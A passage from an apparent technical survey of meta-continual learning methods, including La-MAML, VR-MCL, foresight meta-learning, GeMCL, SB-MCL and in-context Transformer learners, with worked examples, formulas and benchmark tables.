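MER is slow, partly because it tries to align all pairs of tasks with each other. Gupta, Yadav and Paull (2020), in *La-MAML*, align the new task only with the average of all tasks so far, and matched MER's accuracy on MNIST in about a fifth of the time. Their base algorithm, C-MAML, has fixed step sizes. (Its full name is Continual-MAML, but it differs from the Continual-MAML that came with the OSAKA benchmark.) La-MAML, short for look-ahead MAML, adds a separate learning rate for every weight and adjusts all of them after each batch:

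```
given: weights θ, learning rates α (one per weight), empty buffer R
for each batch b = x_1 ... x_k of the current task:
    M ← b and a random sample from R
    θ_0 ← θ
    for i = 1 ... k:                              (inner loop)
        add x_i to R by reservoir sampling
        θ_i ← θ_{i−1} − α ⊙ ∇ loss(x_i; θ_{i−1})
    α ← α − η · ∂ loss(M; θ_k) / ∂α               (rates first)
    θ ← θ_0 − max(0, α) ⊙ ∂ loss(M; θ_k) / ∂θ_0   (then weights)
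```

The inner loop only tries out the new examples on a copy of the weights. The loss on $M$, which mixes old and new examples, then gives the gradient for the rates. Ignoring second derivatives, the gradient for the rate of weight $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha_w}\approx-\,g^{\text{meta}}_w\sum_{i=1}^{k}g^{\text{inner}}_{i,w}$$

where $g^{\text{inner}}_i$ is the gradient at inner step $i$ and $g^{\text{meta}}$ is the gradient of the loss on $M$ after the last step. If the two have the same sign, moving this weight for the new task also helped on the mixed batch, and its rate goes up. If the signs differ, the rate goes down.

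Suppose two weights have rates of 0.1 each, the single inner step has gradient $(1,-2)$, the meta-gradient is $(0.5,\,1)$, and $\eta=0.1$. The gradient for the rates is $-(0.5\times1,\;1\times(-2))=(-0.5,\,2)$. The first rate rises to $0.1+0.05=0.15$, while the second falls to $0.1-0.2=-0.1$, which the algorithm clips to zero. The first weight then moves by $-0.15\times0.5=-0.075$, and the second does not move.

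The new task had pushed the second weight up, but the meta-gradient shows that lowering it would reduce the loss on the mixed batch. Clipping prevents both changes, so La-MAML protects the weight but gives up a possible improvement. The protection can be temporary, because the weight's learning rate rises again if later gradients align. With elastic weight consolidation, by contrast, the penalties accumulate until the network can learn little more.

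Storing a learning rate for every weight takes as much memory as the network itself. *Learning to Continually Learn Rapidly from Few and Noisy Data* (Kuo, Harandi and colleagues, 2021) learns even more rates, one per weight for each past task. *Efficient Meta-Learning for Continual Learning with Taylor Expansion Approximation* (2022) replaces the learned rates with estimates of each weight's importance.

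### Results when the model knows the task

The main tests used small photographs, with CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks of five classes and TinyImageNet into 40. The buffers held 200 and 400 images, or about two per class. The setting was task-incremental, so a guess was right 20% of the time. Each batch arrived only once, although a method could take up to ten updates on it. Final accuracy, in per cent:

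| Method | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 47.9 | 39.4 |
| MER | 51.4 | 44.9 |
| Replay with learned rates | 56.1 | 44.8 |
| C-MAML (fixed rates) | 55.6 | 48.8 |
| Learned rates in the inner loop only | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| La-MAML | 61.2 | 52.6 |

Adding learned rates to plain replay improved it by 8 and 5 points, and C-MAML, which has no learned rates, improved on plain replay by 8 and 9 points. Combining the two gave a larger gain than either alone, but less than their sum. Also using the learned rates for the outer update made little difference on TinyImageNet, and La-MAML performed almost the same as C-MAML on the MNIST streams.

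Gupta and colleagues also tracked accuracy within the stream, over the first five CIFAR-100 tasks. At first, the inner steps on a new batch sharply reduced accuracy on earlier tasks, and the outer update had to restore it. Later, the inner steps reduced it only slightly. This is the kind of transfer along the stream that these methods aim for, although five tasks is a short run.

Joseph and Gu (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments with the original code and got 60.5% and 51.7% for La-MAML, close to the published figures. They were less convinced that the method needs little tuning. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 62.0% as they increased $\eta$ from 0.003 to 0.3, a range over which Gupta and colleagues had reported a difference of only 6%. (The original curve seems to run from about 64% to 72%, in the easier version with several passes through each task.) Even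 the worst setting matched MER. La-MAML learns its step sizes, but someone still has to choose $\eta$ and the initial rates, which Gupta and colleagues did by grid search. Cetin, Carta and Celiktutan (2023), in *A Simple Recipe to Meta-Learn Forward and Backward Transfer*, similarly complain that many popular algorithms in this area need a lot of computation, are unstable and add new hyper-parameters.

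### Class-incremental streams and noisy replay

La-MAML did much worse in *Meta Continual Learning Revisited* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which tested it in a class-incremental setting with only one pass over each example. With 1,000 stored images, it scored below plain replay on all three streams: 33.4% against 43.8% on CIFAR-10 (five tasks), 11.8% against 16.1% on CIFAR-100 (ten tasks), and 6.7% against 11.1% on TinyImageNet (20 tasks). MER scored 36.9% on CIFAR-10, but its results on the other two streams were too unstable to report.

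Their explanation starts from elastic weight consolidation and its relatives. These methods approximate the loss on each old task by a quadratic function around the weights at the end of that task. If $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives for task $i$ (the Hessian), the update on task $j$ is then approximately

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,(H_1+\dots+H_{j-1})^{-1}\,\nabla L_j(\theta)$$

The inverse shrinks the step in directions where the old losses curve sharply, which protects the weights that most affect those losses. But the methods estimate each $H_i$ only once, so the estimates go out of date as the weights move. Wu and colleagues derive an update of the same form for La-MAML, in which the outer loop implicitly re-estimates the Hessian from each replay batch. The derivation assumes a single inner step and weights already close to the optimum for all tasks. The second assumption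 seems unlikely to hold early in a stream.

The new estimate is current but noisy. A random replay batch may contain no images from some earlier task, and then nothing holds back the weights that task depends on. To reduce the noise, Wu and colleagues' method, VR-MCL, carries over part of the previous gradient estimate:

$$\hat g_b=g_b(\theta_b)+r\,\big(\hat g_{b-1}-g_b(\theta_{b-1})\big)$$

where $g_b(\theta)$ is the outer gradient on batch $b$ at weights $\theta$, and $r$ is 0.25. Because the formula uses the same batch at the current and the previous weights, some of the peculiarities of that batch cancel out. VR-MCL reached 56.5%, 19.5% and 13.3% on the three streams, better than every other method in the comparison.

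However, most of that improvement over La-MAML has another cause. La-MAML's loss compares only classes within the same task. That is fine if the model knows the task at test time, but it gives the network no training in telling classes from different tasks apart. Wu and colleagues changed the outer loss to compare all classes so far, and tested the two changes separately on CIFAR-10:

| Outer loss compares | Without variance reduction | With variance reduction |
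|---|---|---|
| Classes within a task | 33.4 | 35.7 |
| All classes so far | 52.4 | 56.5 |

The new loss added about 20 points, and variance reduction added two to four. Drawing larger replay batches, a simpler way to reduce noise, reached 55.0%. So noisy replay seems to hurt, but it explains only a small part of La-MAML's failure. La-MAML failed in the new setting mainly because its loss function had been designed for known tasks, and the outer loop could not change it.

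### Practising on the next few tasks

A replay buffer contains only tasks the model has already learned. Inamdar and colleagues object that existing methods therefore optimise for remembering, and that none trains directly for learning a new task from a few examples. They add that the methods often scale badly to long sequences. They also criticise tests with fewer than ten tasks. That criticism is fair for Vuorio and colleagues, but MER and La-MAML both had tests with 100 tasks. Inamdar and colleagues write that La-MAML used a four-task version of rotated MNIST, but the La-MAML paper reports 20 tasks.

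Their own comparison uses one MNIST sequence of five tasks, one CIFAR-100 sequence of ten, and three sequences of 20. Two of the 20-task sequences split CIFAR-100, one at random and the other by superclass so that the tasks share little. The third rotates MNIST by a further 20° with each task. They saved the model after every task and tested each saved model on all tasks, past and future, after ten gradient steps on 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 examples, which comes to 2,000 tests for a 20-task sequence.

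MER was the only meta-continual method Inamdar and colleagues included, and it did poorly beyond MNIST. It was the only method whose few-shot accuracy on old tasks did not hold steady over the sequence. On the random 20-task split of CIFAR-100, it was also the slowest to adapt to future tasks, even though aligned gradients should help with that. Inamdar and colleagues think the cause is its batch size of one. MER also had only 200 stored images, while the other replay methods had 500, so the comparison is not quite fair to it, and we can't infer from it how La-MAML would have done.

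More important for transfer, the existing methods showed almost no sign of learning to learn, since they adapted to new tasks about as fast late in the sequence as early on.

The proposed remedy, foresight meta-learning, replaces old examples with new ones. Before training on task $t+1$, the learner gets five examples per class from each of the next $L$ tasks, where $L$ is 3 for all but the shortest sequence. It tries a few steps of training on each task separately and adjusts its starting weights so that those steps work better:

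$$\theta'_t=\theta_t-\beta\,\nabla_{\theta}\sum_{i=t+1}^{\min(t+L,\,S)}\mathcal L_i\big(\mathcal T_i^{\text{val}},\,U_k(\theta_t,\mathcal T_i^{\text{train}})\big)$$

Here $S$ is the number of tasks, $U_k$ is training on $k$ examples, and $\mathcal L_i$ is the loss on other examples of the same task. Ordinary training on all the data of task $t+1$ then starts from $\theta'_t$ and can use any continual learning method. In a real stream, the learner would have to stay $L$ tasks behind and store the data it has not yet used, which weakens the advantage over a replay buffer.

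Adding foresight to plain gradient descent, replay and other standard methods mostly improved five-shot accuracy on later tasks, even though the test excluded tasks the learner had seen examples from. On rotated MNIST, it generally beat fine-tuning on the same advance examples, so the extra data didn't account for all of the benefit. Practising on the next tasks as a short sequence worked about as well as practising on them separately. On both 20-task CIFAR-100 sequences, learners with foresight also adapted faster as the stream went on, although the average gain in speed was small. They showed no such trend on rotated MNIST.

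Speed of adaptation here is measured by SAUCE, a new metric. It is the average height of the curve of a model's error against the number of examples, after the curve is rescaled so that the highest error is 1 and the lowest is 0. Lower values are better. The rescaling can hide poor performance. Suppose one model has errors of 80%, 40% and 40% after zero, one and two examples, and another has 50%, 30% and 10%. The first scores 0.25 and the second 0.5, so the first counts as faster although its error is higher at every point. This may be why foresight improved SAUCE on the superclass split of CIFAR-100 while lowering five-shot accuracy on future tasks. Inamdar and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the lack of shared structure between those tasks.

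## GeMCL and SB-MCL: trained features with an exact Bayesian update

All the methods so far learn from the stream by gradient descent, so the step size matters a lot. A simpler alternative is to train only the features and then keep statistics on them, such as the average feature values of each class. An average doesn't depend on the order of the examples, so the learner builds the same classifier whether the tasks arrive one after another or mixed together. This removes one cause of failure on long sequences, but the learner can still fail if the features don't suit the new data.

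### Class averages

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, designed their method for learning new classes from a few examples, not for continual learning. An encoder $f_\phi$ turns each image into a list of features. The prototype $c_k$ of class $k$ is the mean of the features of its training images, and a new image most likely belongs to the class with the nearest prototype:

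$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(-\|f_\phi(x)-c_k\|^2\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(-\|f_\phi(x)-c_j\|^2\big)}$$

In each practice episode, the model computes prototypes from some of the images and classifies the others. The outer loop then changes the encoder to make the correct classes more probable. There are no inner gradient steps to differentiate through.

On a stream, the learner only needs a running mean. When the $n$-th image of class $k$ arrives, it sets

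$$c_k\leftarrow c_k+\tfrac1n\big(f_\phi(x)-c_k\big)$$

and leaves every other prototype alone. Snell and colleagues point out that the result is a linear classifier, with weights $2c_k$ and bias $-\|c_k\|^2$ for class $k$. A single linear layer on top of OML's encoder has the same form, but there each gradient step changes the weights of every class.

Accuracy still falls as classes are added, because there are more wrong prototypes that a test image might be closest to. The same drop would happen if all the classes had arrived together, so it isn't forgetting.

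The formula works for any number of classes and images, but the encoder may still depend on the practice episodes. Snell and colleagues got better results on five-class problems when the practice episodes had 20 classes rather than five, perhaps because harder episodes force the encoder to make finer distinctions. Results were usually best when the practice episodes had the same number of images per class as the test.

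### GeMCL also stores how much each class varies

Comparing distances to class averages ignores that some classes vary more than others. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in class A, and mean 6 and standard deviation 4 in class B. An image with the value 2.5 is closer to A's mean, but that value is unusual for A and ordinary for B. If both classes follow a normal distribution, the value is about four times as likely under B.

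GeMCL therefore models each class as a Gaussian (a normal distribution) with its own mean and variance for every feature. With $d$ features, the learner stores $d$ means, $d$ averages of squares and a count, or $2d+1$ numbers per class, however many images arrive. With only one image, the measured variance would be zero, so GeMCL combines it with a prior, an expectation based on the practice classes. In a slightly simplified version that performs about as well, the estimated variance of a feature is

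$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{2\beta_0+n\,s^2}{2\alpha_0+n-1}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance among the $n$ images so far, and $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ are fitted to the practice classes. After one image the estimate is $\beta_0/\alpha_0$, and after many it approaches $s^2$.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained the Omniglot encoder on episodes of 20 characters with five images each, and tested it on 600 new characters with 15 images each. (They chose the best version of the encoder on validation episodes with 200 characters.) For Mini-ImageNet, practice episodes had 20 classes with 10 images each, and test episodes had 20 new classes with 100 images each. They compared GeMCL with their simplified version of OML, and with a variant that updates only the weights of the current image's class. Accuracy in per cent:

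| Learner | Omniglot, in order | Omniglot, shuffled | Mini-ImageNet, in order | Mini-ImageNet, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all classes' weights | 61.9 | 82.9 | 31.1 | 48.9 |
| Gradient descent on the current class only | 72.8 | 86.8 | 53.2 | 57.0 |
| GeMCL | 86.9 | 86.9 | 59.2 | 59.2 |

GeMCL necessarily gets the same score in both orders. It also handled 30 times as many characters as a practice episode contains, without anyone retuning a step size. The middle row suggests that much of the forgetting in the top row came from changing the weights of absent classes, although the variant in that row also rescales the weights.

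Most of GeMCL's lead over class averages comes from how it trains its encoder, and the stored variances contribute little. Prototypical Networks, with their own trained encoder, reached 83.7% on Omniglot and 54.8% on Mini-ImageNet. Using GeMCL's update on the same encoder gave 83.7% and 55.4%. But plain class averages on GeMCL's encoder reached 86.6% and 58.7%, almost as good as GeMCL itself. During GeMCL's training, the prior keeps all the variances close to 10, which makes the classifier's predictions much less confident than those of a Prototypical Network. The two methods may differ mostly in how they scale distances.

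### Which models have a summary of fixed size

GeMCL can discard an image after updating $2d+1$ numbers because those numbers contain all the information from the image needed to estimate the Gaussian. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. For example, the number of heads and the number of tosses are enough to estimate a coin's bias, and the order of the tosses adds no information.

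Many distributions have no such short summary. The Cauchy distribution looks like a Gaussian with much heavier tails, but a lossless estimate of its centre requires keeping all the observations. The distributions that do allow a short summary mostly belong to the exponential family, whose densities can be written as

$$p(x\mid\theta)=h(x)\,\exp\big(\eta(\theta)\cdot T(x)-A(\theta)\big)$$

where $T(x)$ is a fixed list of numbers computed from the example. The Gaussian is one of them, with $T(x)=(x,x^2)$. Multiplying the densities of $n$ independent examples adds up the exponents, so the sum of the $T(x_i)$ and the count $n$ are sufficient, and neither depends on order.

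The Fisher–Darmois–Koopman–Pitman theorem gives the converse. Suppose independent examples come from one distribution in a family. Under certain regularity conditions, if the family has a sufficient statistic whose size stays bounded as the number of examples grows, it must be an exponential family. *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic* (Koopman, 1936) was one of the first papers to study this. According to *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971), Koopman's and Pitman's versions assumed a density that is differentiable in both the data and the parameter. The range of possible values also must not depend on the parameter, or the theorem fails. For example, if the data are spread evenly between 0 and an unknown maximum, the largest value so far is a sufficient statistic, but the family is not exponential.

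Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Continually Learn with the Bayesian Principle*, built a general method, sequential Bayesian meta-continual learning (SB-MCL), on this theorem. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over an unknown quantity. Each new example turns the current distribution (the prior) into an updated one (the posterior), which serves as the prior for the next example. Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, surveys many methods that follow this scheme. Often the unknown quantity is a neural network's weights, whose exact posterior is too complicated to compute. Elastic weight consolidation is one such method, and its approximations lose information. SB-MCL instead keeps its neural networks frozen during the stream and updates only a simple statistical model, whose posterior it can compute exactly.

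Lee and colleagues conclude that with any other kind of posterior and a memory that doesn't grow, "forgetting becomes inevitable". This goes a little beyond the theorem, which rules out a lossless summary of fixed size but doesn't establish how much a lossy one would hurt performance. A learner could lose some information without giving any wrong answers. The guarantee for SB-MCL also covers only the features. The summary keeps everything the simple model can use from them, but if the encoder has already discarded the difference between two characters, no statistic can recover it.

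### The Gaussian update, worked through

In its general form, SB-MCL describes everything specific to an episode by a list $z$ of 512 unknown numbers. A trained network looks at each example and produces an estimate $\hat z_t$ of $z$, with a precision $P_t$ for each number. Precision is one divided by the variance, so it is high when the estimate is reliable. If the current posterior has mean $\mu_{t-1}$ and precision $\Lambda_{t-1}$, the new one has

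$$\Lambda_t=\Lambda_{t-1}+P_t,\qquad \mu_t=\frac{\Lambda_{t-1}\,\mu_{t-1}+P_t\,\hat z_t}{\Lambda_t}$$

For instance, a single number might have prior mean 0 and precision 1. The first example gives the estimate 2 with precision 3, so the precision becomes $1+3=4$ and the mean becomes $(1\times0+3\times2)/4=1.5$. The second example gives the estimate −1 with precision 4, so the precision becomes $4+4=8$ and the mean becomes $(4\times1.5+4\times(-1))/8=0.25$.

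In the opposite order, the first step gives precision 5 and mean $-4/5=-0.8$. The second gives precision 8 and mean $(5\times(-0.8)+3\times2)/8=0.25$, the same final values as before.

The update for the mean can also be written like a gradient step:

$$\mu_t=\mu_{t-1}+\frac{P_t}{\Lambda_t}\,(\hat z_t-\mu_{t-1})$$

The step size is $3/4$ for the first example above and $4/8$ for the second. It depends on how reliable the example is compared with everything so far, so it tends to shrink as the stream goes on. With a fixed step size of 0.5, the mean would end at 0 in the first order and at 0.75 in the second, because the latest example always counts most. This problem forced users of OML to search for a new step size for each stream length.

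After the stream ends, a second network takes $z$ and each test input and produces the answer. The outer loop trains both networks together. Since the order of the examples makes no difference, training can process all the examples of an episode at once, and it needs no second-order gradients. Meta-training for classification took 40 minutes, compared with 1.2 hours for a Transformer and 6.5 hours for OML on the same kind of graphics processor.

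Prototypical Networks and GeMCL are special cases of SB-MCL in which $z$ holds the class means and, for GeMCL, also the class variances. ALPaCA, which predicts numbers instead of classes, is another special case, where $z$ is the weight matrix of a linear model on top of the encoder. In the experiments, the results labelled SB-MCL come from GeMCL for classification, ALPaCA for sine waves, and the general version for the other problems.

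### Longer streams than in practice

Lee and colleagues trained every method on streams of ten tasks with ten examples each, then tested it on streams with up to 500 tasks, or up to 200 examples per task. They tuned all settings for the practice length only. In the classification test, each task was one character from CASIA, a large collection of Chinese handwriting, and the test characters were new. The table gives the error rates in per cent:

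| Test stream | OML | Transformer | GeMCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 characters, 10 images each (as in practice) | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 20 characters, 10 images each | 3.3 | 51.0 | 0.3 |
| 100 characters, 10 images each | 15.9 | 90.3 | 1.2 |
| 500 characters, 10 images each | 56.4 | 98.0 | 3.6 |
| 10 characters, 20 images each | 1.9 | 50.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 characters, 50 images each | 2.6 | 80.0 | 0.1 |
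| 10 characters, 200 images each | 3.9 | 89.9 | 0.2 |

This is strong evidence of length generalisation for GeMCL. Its error rises with the number of characters, but by the end it has to choose among 500 of them, and the order of the stream can't be causing the rise.

OML got worse even when it received more images of the same ten characters. More examples should help, but they also require OML to take more gradient steps.

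The Transformer, which reads the whole stream as one long input, did best or nearly best at the practice length and then collapsed. Its errors follow a pattern. A practice stream had 100 images, and 100 images cover half of the characters in a stream of 20 characters with ten images each, a tenth of them in a stream of 100, and a fiftieth in a stream of 500. These fractions are almost exactly the Transformer's accuracies. They also fit the rows with 20 and 50 images per character, where 100 images cover five and two of the ten characters. So the Transformer seems to have made use of only about 100 images, however many it received. (With more characters it also needs labels it never practised with, but that can't explain the failures with ten.)

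Lack of capacity doesn't explain the collapse either. In their 2023 paper, Lee and colleagues trained a Transformer on streams of 100 CASIA characters with five images each. Its error on new streams of the same length was 1.0%, compared with 0.8% for GeMCL and 6.8% for OML.

Outside classification, the advantage of the exact update is smaller. The table shows the loss with ten tasks, as in practice, and with 500. In the second problem, the model receives the top half of a character and must draw the bottom half. In the third, it must estimate how far a character has been rotated.

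| Problem | OML | Transformer | SB-MCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves | 0.016 → 0.484 | 0.001 → 0.615 | 0.001 → 0.228 |
| Completing a character | 0.105 → 0.111 | 0.097 → 0.347 | 0.100 → 0.109 |
| Rotation of a character | 0.052 → 0.053 | 0.034 → 0.150 | 0.039 → 0.047 |

SB-MCL clearly outperforms the Transformer on long streams. On the completion benchmark, however, it only narrowly beats OML, and a version of OML that needs less compute matched it at 500 tasks.

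The sine-wave results show a limit to the claim that these methods don't forget. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call a model immune to catastrophic forgetting if it ends up the same after ordered and shuffled training. ALPaCA meets that definition, but its loss still rose about 200-fold. All 500 waves share one weight matrix, and the update finds the best compromise between them, so predictions for the first wave can get worse as others arrive. A network trained from scratch on the shuffled data also did poorly, with a loss of 0.198. GeMCL largely avoids this problem by keeping separate statistics for each class, so its memory grows with the number of classes, though not with the number of images.

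### Exact updates on poor features

The update formula will process any features, good or bad. To see how much the encoder matters, Banayeeanzade and colleagues applied GeMCL's update to encoders trained in different ways, with the same test streams as before. None of these learners can forget, but their accuracies (in per cent) are far apart:

| Encoder | Omniglot | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
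| Random weights | 37.6 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary pretraining | 75.9 | 55.9 |
| Meta-trained for gradient descent, similar to OML | 84.9 | 43.4 |
| Meta-trained for GeMCL | 86.9 | 59.2 |

Ordinary pretraining used the practice classes of the same dataset, without episodes. With the exact update, the pretrained features did better than the OML-like learner with its own meta-trained features. Meta-training for GeMCL added only about three points over ordinary pretraining on photographs, but 11 on Omniglot.

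A simple statistical model can also be less accurate than gradient descent when forgetting isn't an issue. On the pretrained Mini-ImageNet features, gradient descent reached 60.9% when the images arrived shuffled, compared with GeMCL's 55.9%. The update is exact in that it gives the same result as fitting the model to all the data at once, but a different model may fit better.

All these encoders except the random one had trained on classes from the dataset they were tested on. Lee and colleagues instead meta-trained on CASIA and tested on Omniglot. GeMCL's error on ten characters was 2.3%, compared with 0.8% after meta-training on Omniglot. For OML, the same change raised the error from 4.6% to 44.5%. OML's features must limit interference as well as separate the new characters, and interference may have caused the increase, although the experiment can't confirm this. The Linear Transformer,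 a variant that needs less compute and has a fixed-size memory, had a slightly lower error after meta-training on CASIA (10.2%) than on Omniglot (12.5%), probably because CASIA has many more characters.

The exact update helped much less on the rotation problem. SB-MCL's loss was 0.039 on new CASIA characters and 0.640 on Omniglot, where random guessing would score about 1. The other methods did even worse, with losses from 0.736 to 0.931. SB-MCL's update is exact and unaffected by order on both datasets, so the higher loss on Omniglot must come from the trained networks that supply its estimates and turn $z$ into an answer. Going from one kind of handwriting to another is also a fairly small change of data, and none of the experiments test a learner on photographs after training it on handwriting.

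More data from the stream can't improve the encoder, because it is frozen. A thousand images of a new kind would give very precise class averages, but the features being averaged may still not separate the classes. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the encoder limits both forward and backward transfer, and suggest training it further during the stream. But that would bring back a form of forgetting, because the stored averages were computed with the old encoder and the learner no longer has the images to recompute them.

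Ignoring order can be a drawback. Lee and colleagues give the example of a curriculum, in which later lessons build on earlier ones. GeMCL also assumes that all images with the same label come from one unchanging distribution, which is reasonable in the class-incremental setting but not in the domain-incremental one. If the label "even" covers 0s in the first task and 2s in the second, GeMCL fits a single Gaussian to both, with a mean somewhere between the two digits. That works only if the encoder places 0s and 2s close together, but an encoder trained to tell characters apart has learned to separate them.

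## Transformers that learn a task sequence in one forward pass

In GeMCL and SB-MCL, people chose the update rule, and the outer loop trained only the networks around it. A Transformer can learn nearly the whole rule. Lee and colleagues (2023) point out that a continual learning episode looks like the sequences that language models handle. The training stream $(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_T,y_T)$ is followed by a test input $x_n$, and the model has to predict the next item, $y_n$. The Transformer learns the tasks in a single forward pass, without changing its weights. This is similar to in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

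### The inner loop, item by item

Attention is the part of a Transformer that carries information from one position in a sequence to another. For each item, every attention head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each a list of $d$ numbers. The head compares the query with the keys of all items so far and returns a weighted average of their values, with most weight on the closest matches:

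$$o_t=\sum_{j\le t}\text{softmax}_j\Big(\frac{q_t\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\Big)\,v_j$$

The main model has four layers with eight heads each. For an Omniglot episode of 20 characters with five images each, the inner loop goes like this:

1. The memory $h_0$ starts empty. Each character gets a random label code from a vocabulary of 20 tokens.
2. A convolutional encoder turns the first image into a vector. As the vector passes through the layers, each head adds a key and a value to the memory.
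3. The label code goes in as the next item, and each head adds another key and value. Since the label can attend to the image before it, the memory can link the two.
4. The other 99 pairs follow in the same way, after which each head holds 200 keys and 200 values.
5. A test image goes in as item 201. Its queries search the memory, and the last layer gives each of the 20 codes a probability.

The fixed weights $\eta$ and the memory $h_t$ together act as the updated model $f_{\theta_t}$. Gradient methods use the label only to compute an error, but the transformer takes it as an input, so the outer loop can train the transformer to use it in other ways.

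The codes are random so that the model can handle new classes. A token trained to mean one character would be useless for a character that first appears in meta-testing, so the same 20 trained tokens stand for different characters in every episode. Lee and colleagues also tried giving each new class a random vector, but that failed, probably because the trained weights didn't fit such vectors. Codes of two or three tokens from a vocabulary of eight worked almost as well as the 20 tokens, with errors of 0.5% and 0.6% on CASIA instead of 0.4%. Three tokens allow 512 different codes, which might help with streams that have many more classes than the meta-training streams, but the test had only 20 classes.

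The outer loop minimises the usual next-token loss on the test labels, $-\sum_n\log p(y_n\mid x_n,h_T;\eta)$. It needs no second-order gradients and can process a whole stream in parallel. Early runs often failed because the attention heads spread their attention evenly over the stream. Lee and colleagues fixed this by guiding the learned rule with a hand-designed extra loss for the first 10,000 steps, which rewards half of the heads for attending to training examples from the test image's own task.

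### A memory that grows with the stream

A continual learner is not supposed to go back to earlier data, but attention reaches every earlier example. Lee and colleagues reply that the queries search only stored keys and values, never the raw images. Each item attends only to items before it, so its keys and values stay the same once computed. The Transformer can therefore process the stream one example at a time, like any recurrent network.

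This answers the objection about access, but not the one about storage. The model keeps 8,192 numbers for each labelled image: a 512-number key and a 512-number value in each of four layers, for both the image and its label. A 32×32 greyscale image has only 1,024 numbers, so a replay buffer holding every image would be smaller. Zhao and Gong (2024) object in *Learning Mamba as a Continual Learner* that such a memory "amounts to storing the whole data pool". The computation per example also grows with the length of the stream, so the total computation grows with the square of that length. Lee and colleagues themselves compare the standard Transformer to continual learning methods that add new parts to the network for each task.

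Their reply wouldn't apply to the Transformer in *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026), where the labelled examples attend to each other in both directions. A new example changes what the network computes for the old ones, so the network has to process them again.

### Linear attention and its cost in accuracy

Linear attention keeps the memory at a fixed size by adding everything into the same two sums. It passes queries and keys through a function $\phi$ with positive outputs, and each head stores only

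$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\phi(k_t)\,v_t^{\top},\qquad d_t=d_{t-1}+\phi(k_t)$$

The output is $S_t^{\top}\phi(q_t)$ divided by $d_t\cdot\phi(q_t)$. In the Linear Transformer that Lee and colleagues tested, the sums $S_t$ and $d_t$ contain about 133,000 numbers in total, the same amount that the standard model stores for 16 labelled images.

Old examples stay in the sums, but they get mixed up with new ones. Suppose one stored example has $\phi(k)=(1,\,0.2)$ and value 1, and another has $\phi(k)=(0.2,\,1)$ and value 0. A query that matches the first exactly gives the two examples weights of 1.04 and 0.4, so the output is 0.72 instead of 1. With ten examples of the second kind, the output falls to 0.21. Standard attention can avoid most of this mixing because its softmax exaggerates differences in how well examples match the query. If the matching example gets 400 times the weight of each non-matching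 one, the output is still 0.98 with ten non-matching examples. Training can make the overlaps in linear attention small, but each head has only 64 features with which to keep examples apart.

The table shows results for 100 tasks with five examples each, in both training and testing. The first two rows are error rates in percent, and the others are losses. GeMCL handles only classification.

| Problem | OML | GeMCL | Linear Transformer | Transformer |
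|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA characters | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| MS-Celeb-1M faces | 54.5 | 44.4 | 45.3 | 40.5 |
| Sine waves | 0.0498 | – | 0.0139 | 0.0031 |
| Rotation of a character | 0.524 | – | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Completing a character | 0.1087 | – | 0.1084 | 0.0989 |

Linear attention costs 1.3 percentage points on characters and 4.8 on faces. With 20 tasks, it cost only 0.3 and 2.4 points, so the price rises as more examples share the same memory. (OML's rotation result is probably a training failure, since OML got about 0.05 on this problem in the 2024 experiments on SB-MCL.)

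Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analyse this kind of mixing mathematically. Their model is a single layer of linear attention, and each task is a linear function $y=w_t\cdot x$ that the model has to infer from examples in the prompt. In the simplest case, with many examples, the prediction during task $t$ is approximately

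$$\hat y\approx x\cdot\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}w_s$$

so the model uses the average of all the functions so far. If the first task is $y=2x$ and the second is $y=-2x$, it predicts roughly 0 for every input in the second task. More examples reduce the random error but not this bias. However, the inputs look the same in every task, so the model can't tell from them which function applies. In image classification the test image itself indicates which part of the memory is relevant, and a deeper network can learn to use that.

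### From 60 practice classes to almost 100,000

To see how meta-overfitting depends on the size of the dataset, Lee and colleagues ran the same experiment, with 20 tasks of five examples each, on four datasets. After setting aside the test classes, CIFAR-100 had 60 classes of photographs for practice, Omniglot had 963 characters, CASIA had about 6,400, and MS-Celeb-1M had up to 99,000 celebrities. The OML and ANML versions also learned their step sizes in the outer loop, unlike the originals. Each cell gives the error in per cent on practice episodes, then on new ones:

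| Method | CIFAR-100 | Omniglot | CASIA | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks | 0.0 → 76.6 | 0.0 → 3.8 | 0.2 → 0.4 | 32.5 → 33.6 |
| GeMCL | 0.0 → 76.6 | 0.0 → 3.8 | 0.2 → 0.4 | 32.1 → 33.3 |
| OML | 0.6 → 89.9 | 0.1 → 24.8 | 2.8 → 3.2 | 41.8 → 42.5 |
| ANML | 0.4 → 88.1 | 0.0 → 31.0 | 3.7 → 4.3 | 43.8 → 44.8 |
| Transformer | 0.0 → 82.8 | 0.0 → 13.7 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 29.1 → 30.0 |
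| Linear Transformer | 0.1 → 83.4 | 0.0 → 36.0 | 0.4 → 0.7 | 31.1 → 32.4 |
| Performer (another linear attention) | 0.0 → 82.9 | 0.1 → 37.1 | 0.5 → 0.7 | 32.5 → 33.7 |
| No practice episodes, shuffled data | 73.3 | 35.0 | 41.7 | 63.3 |

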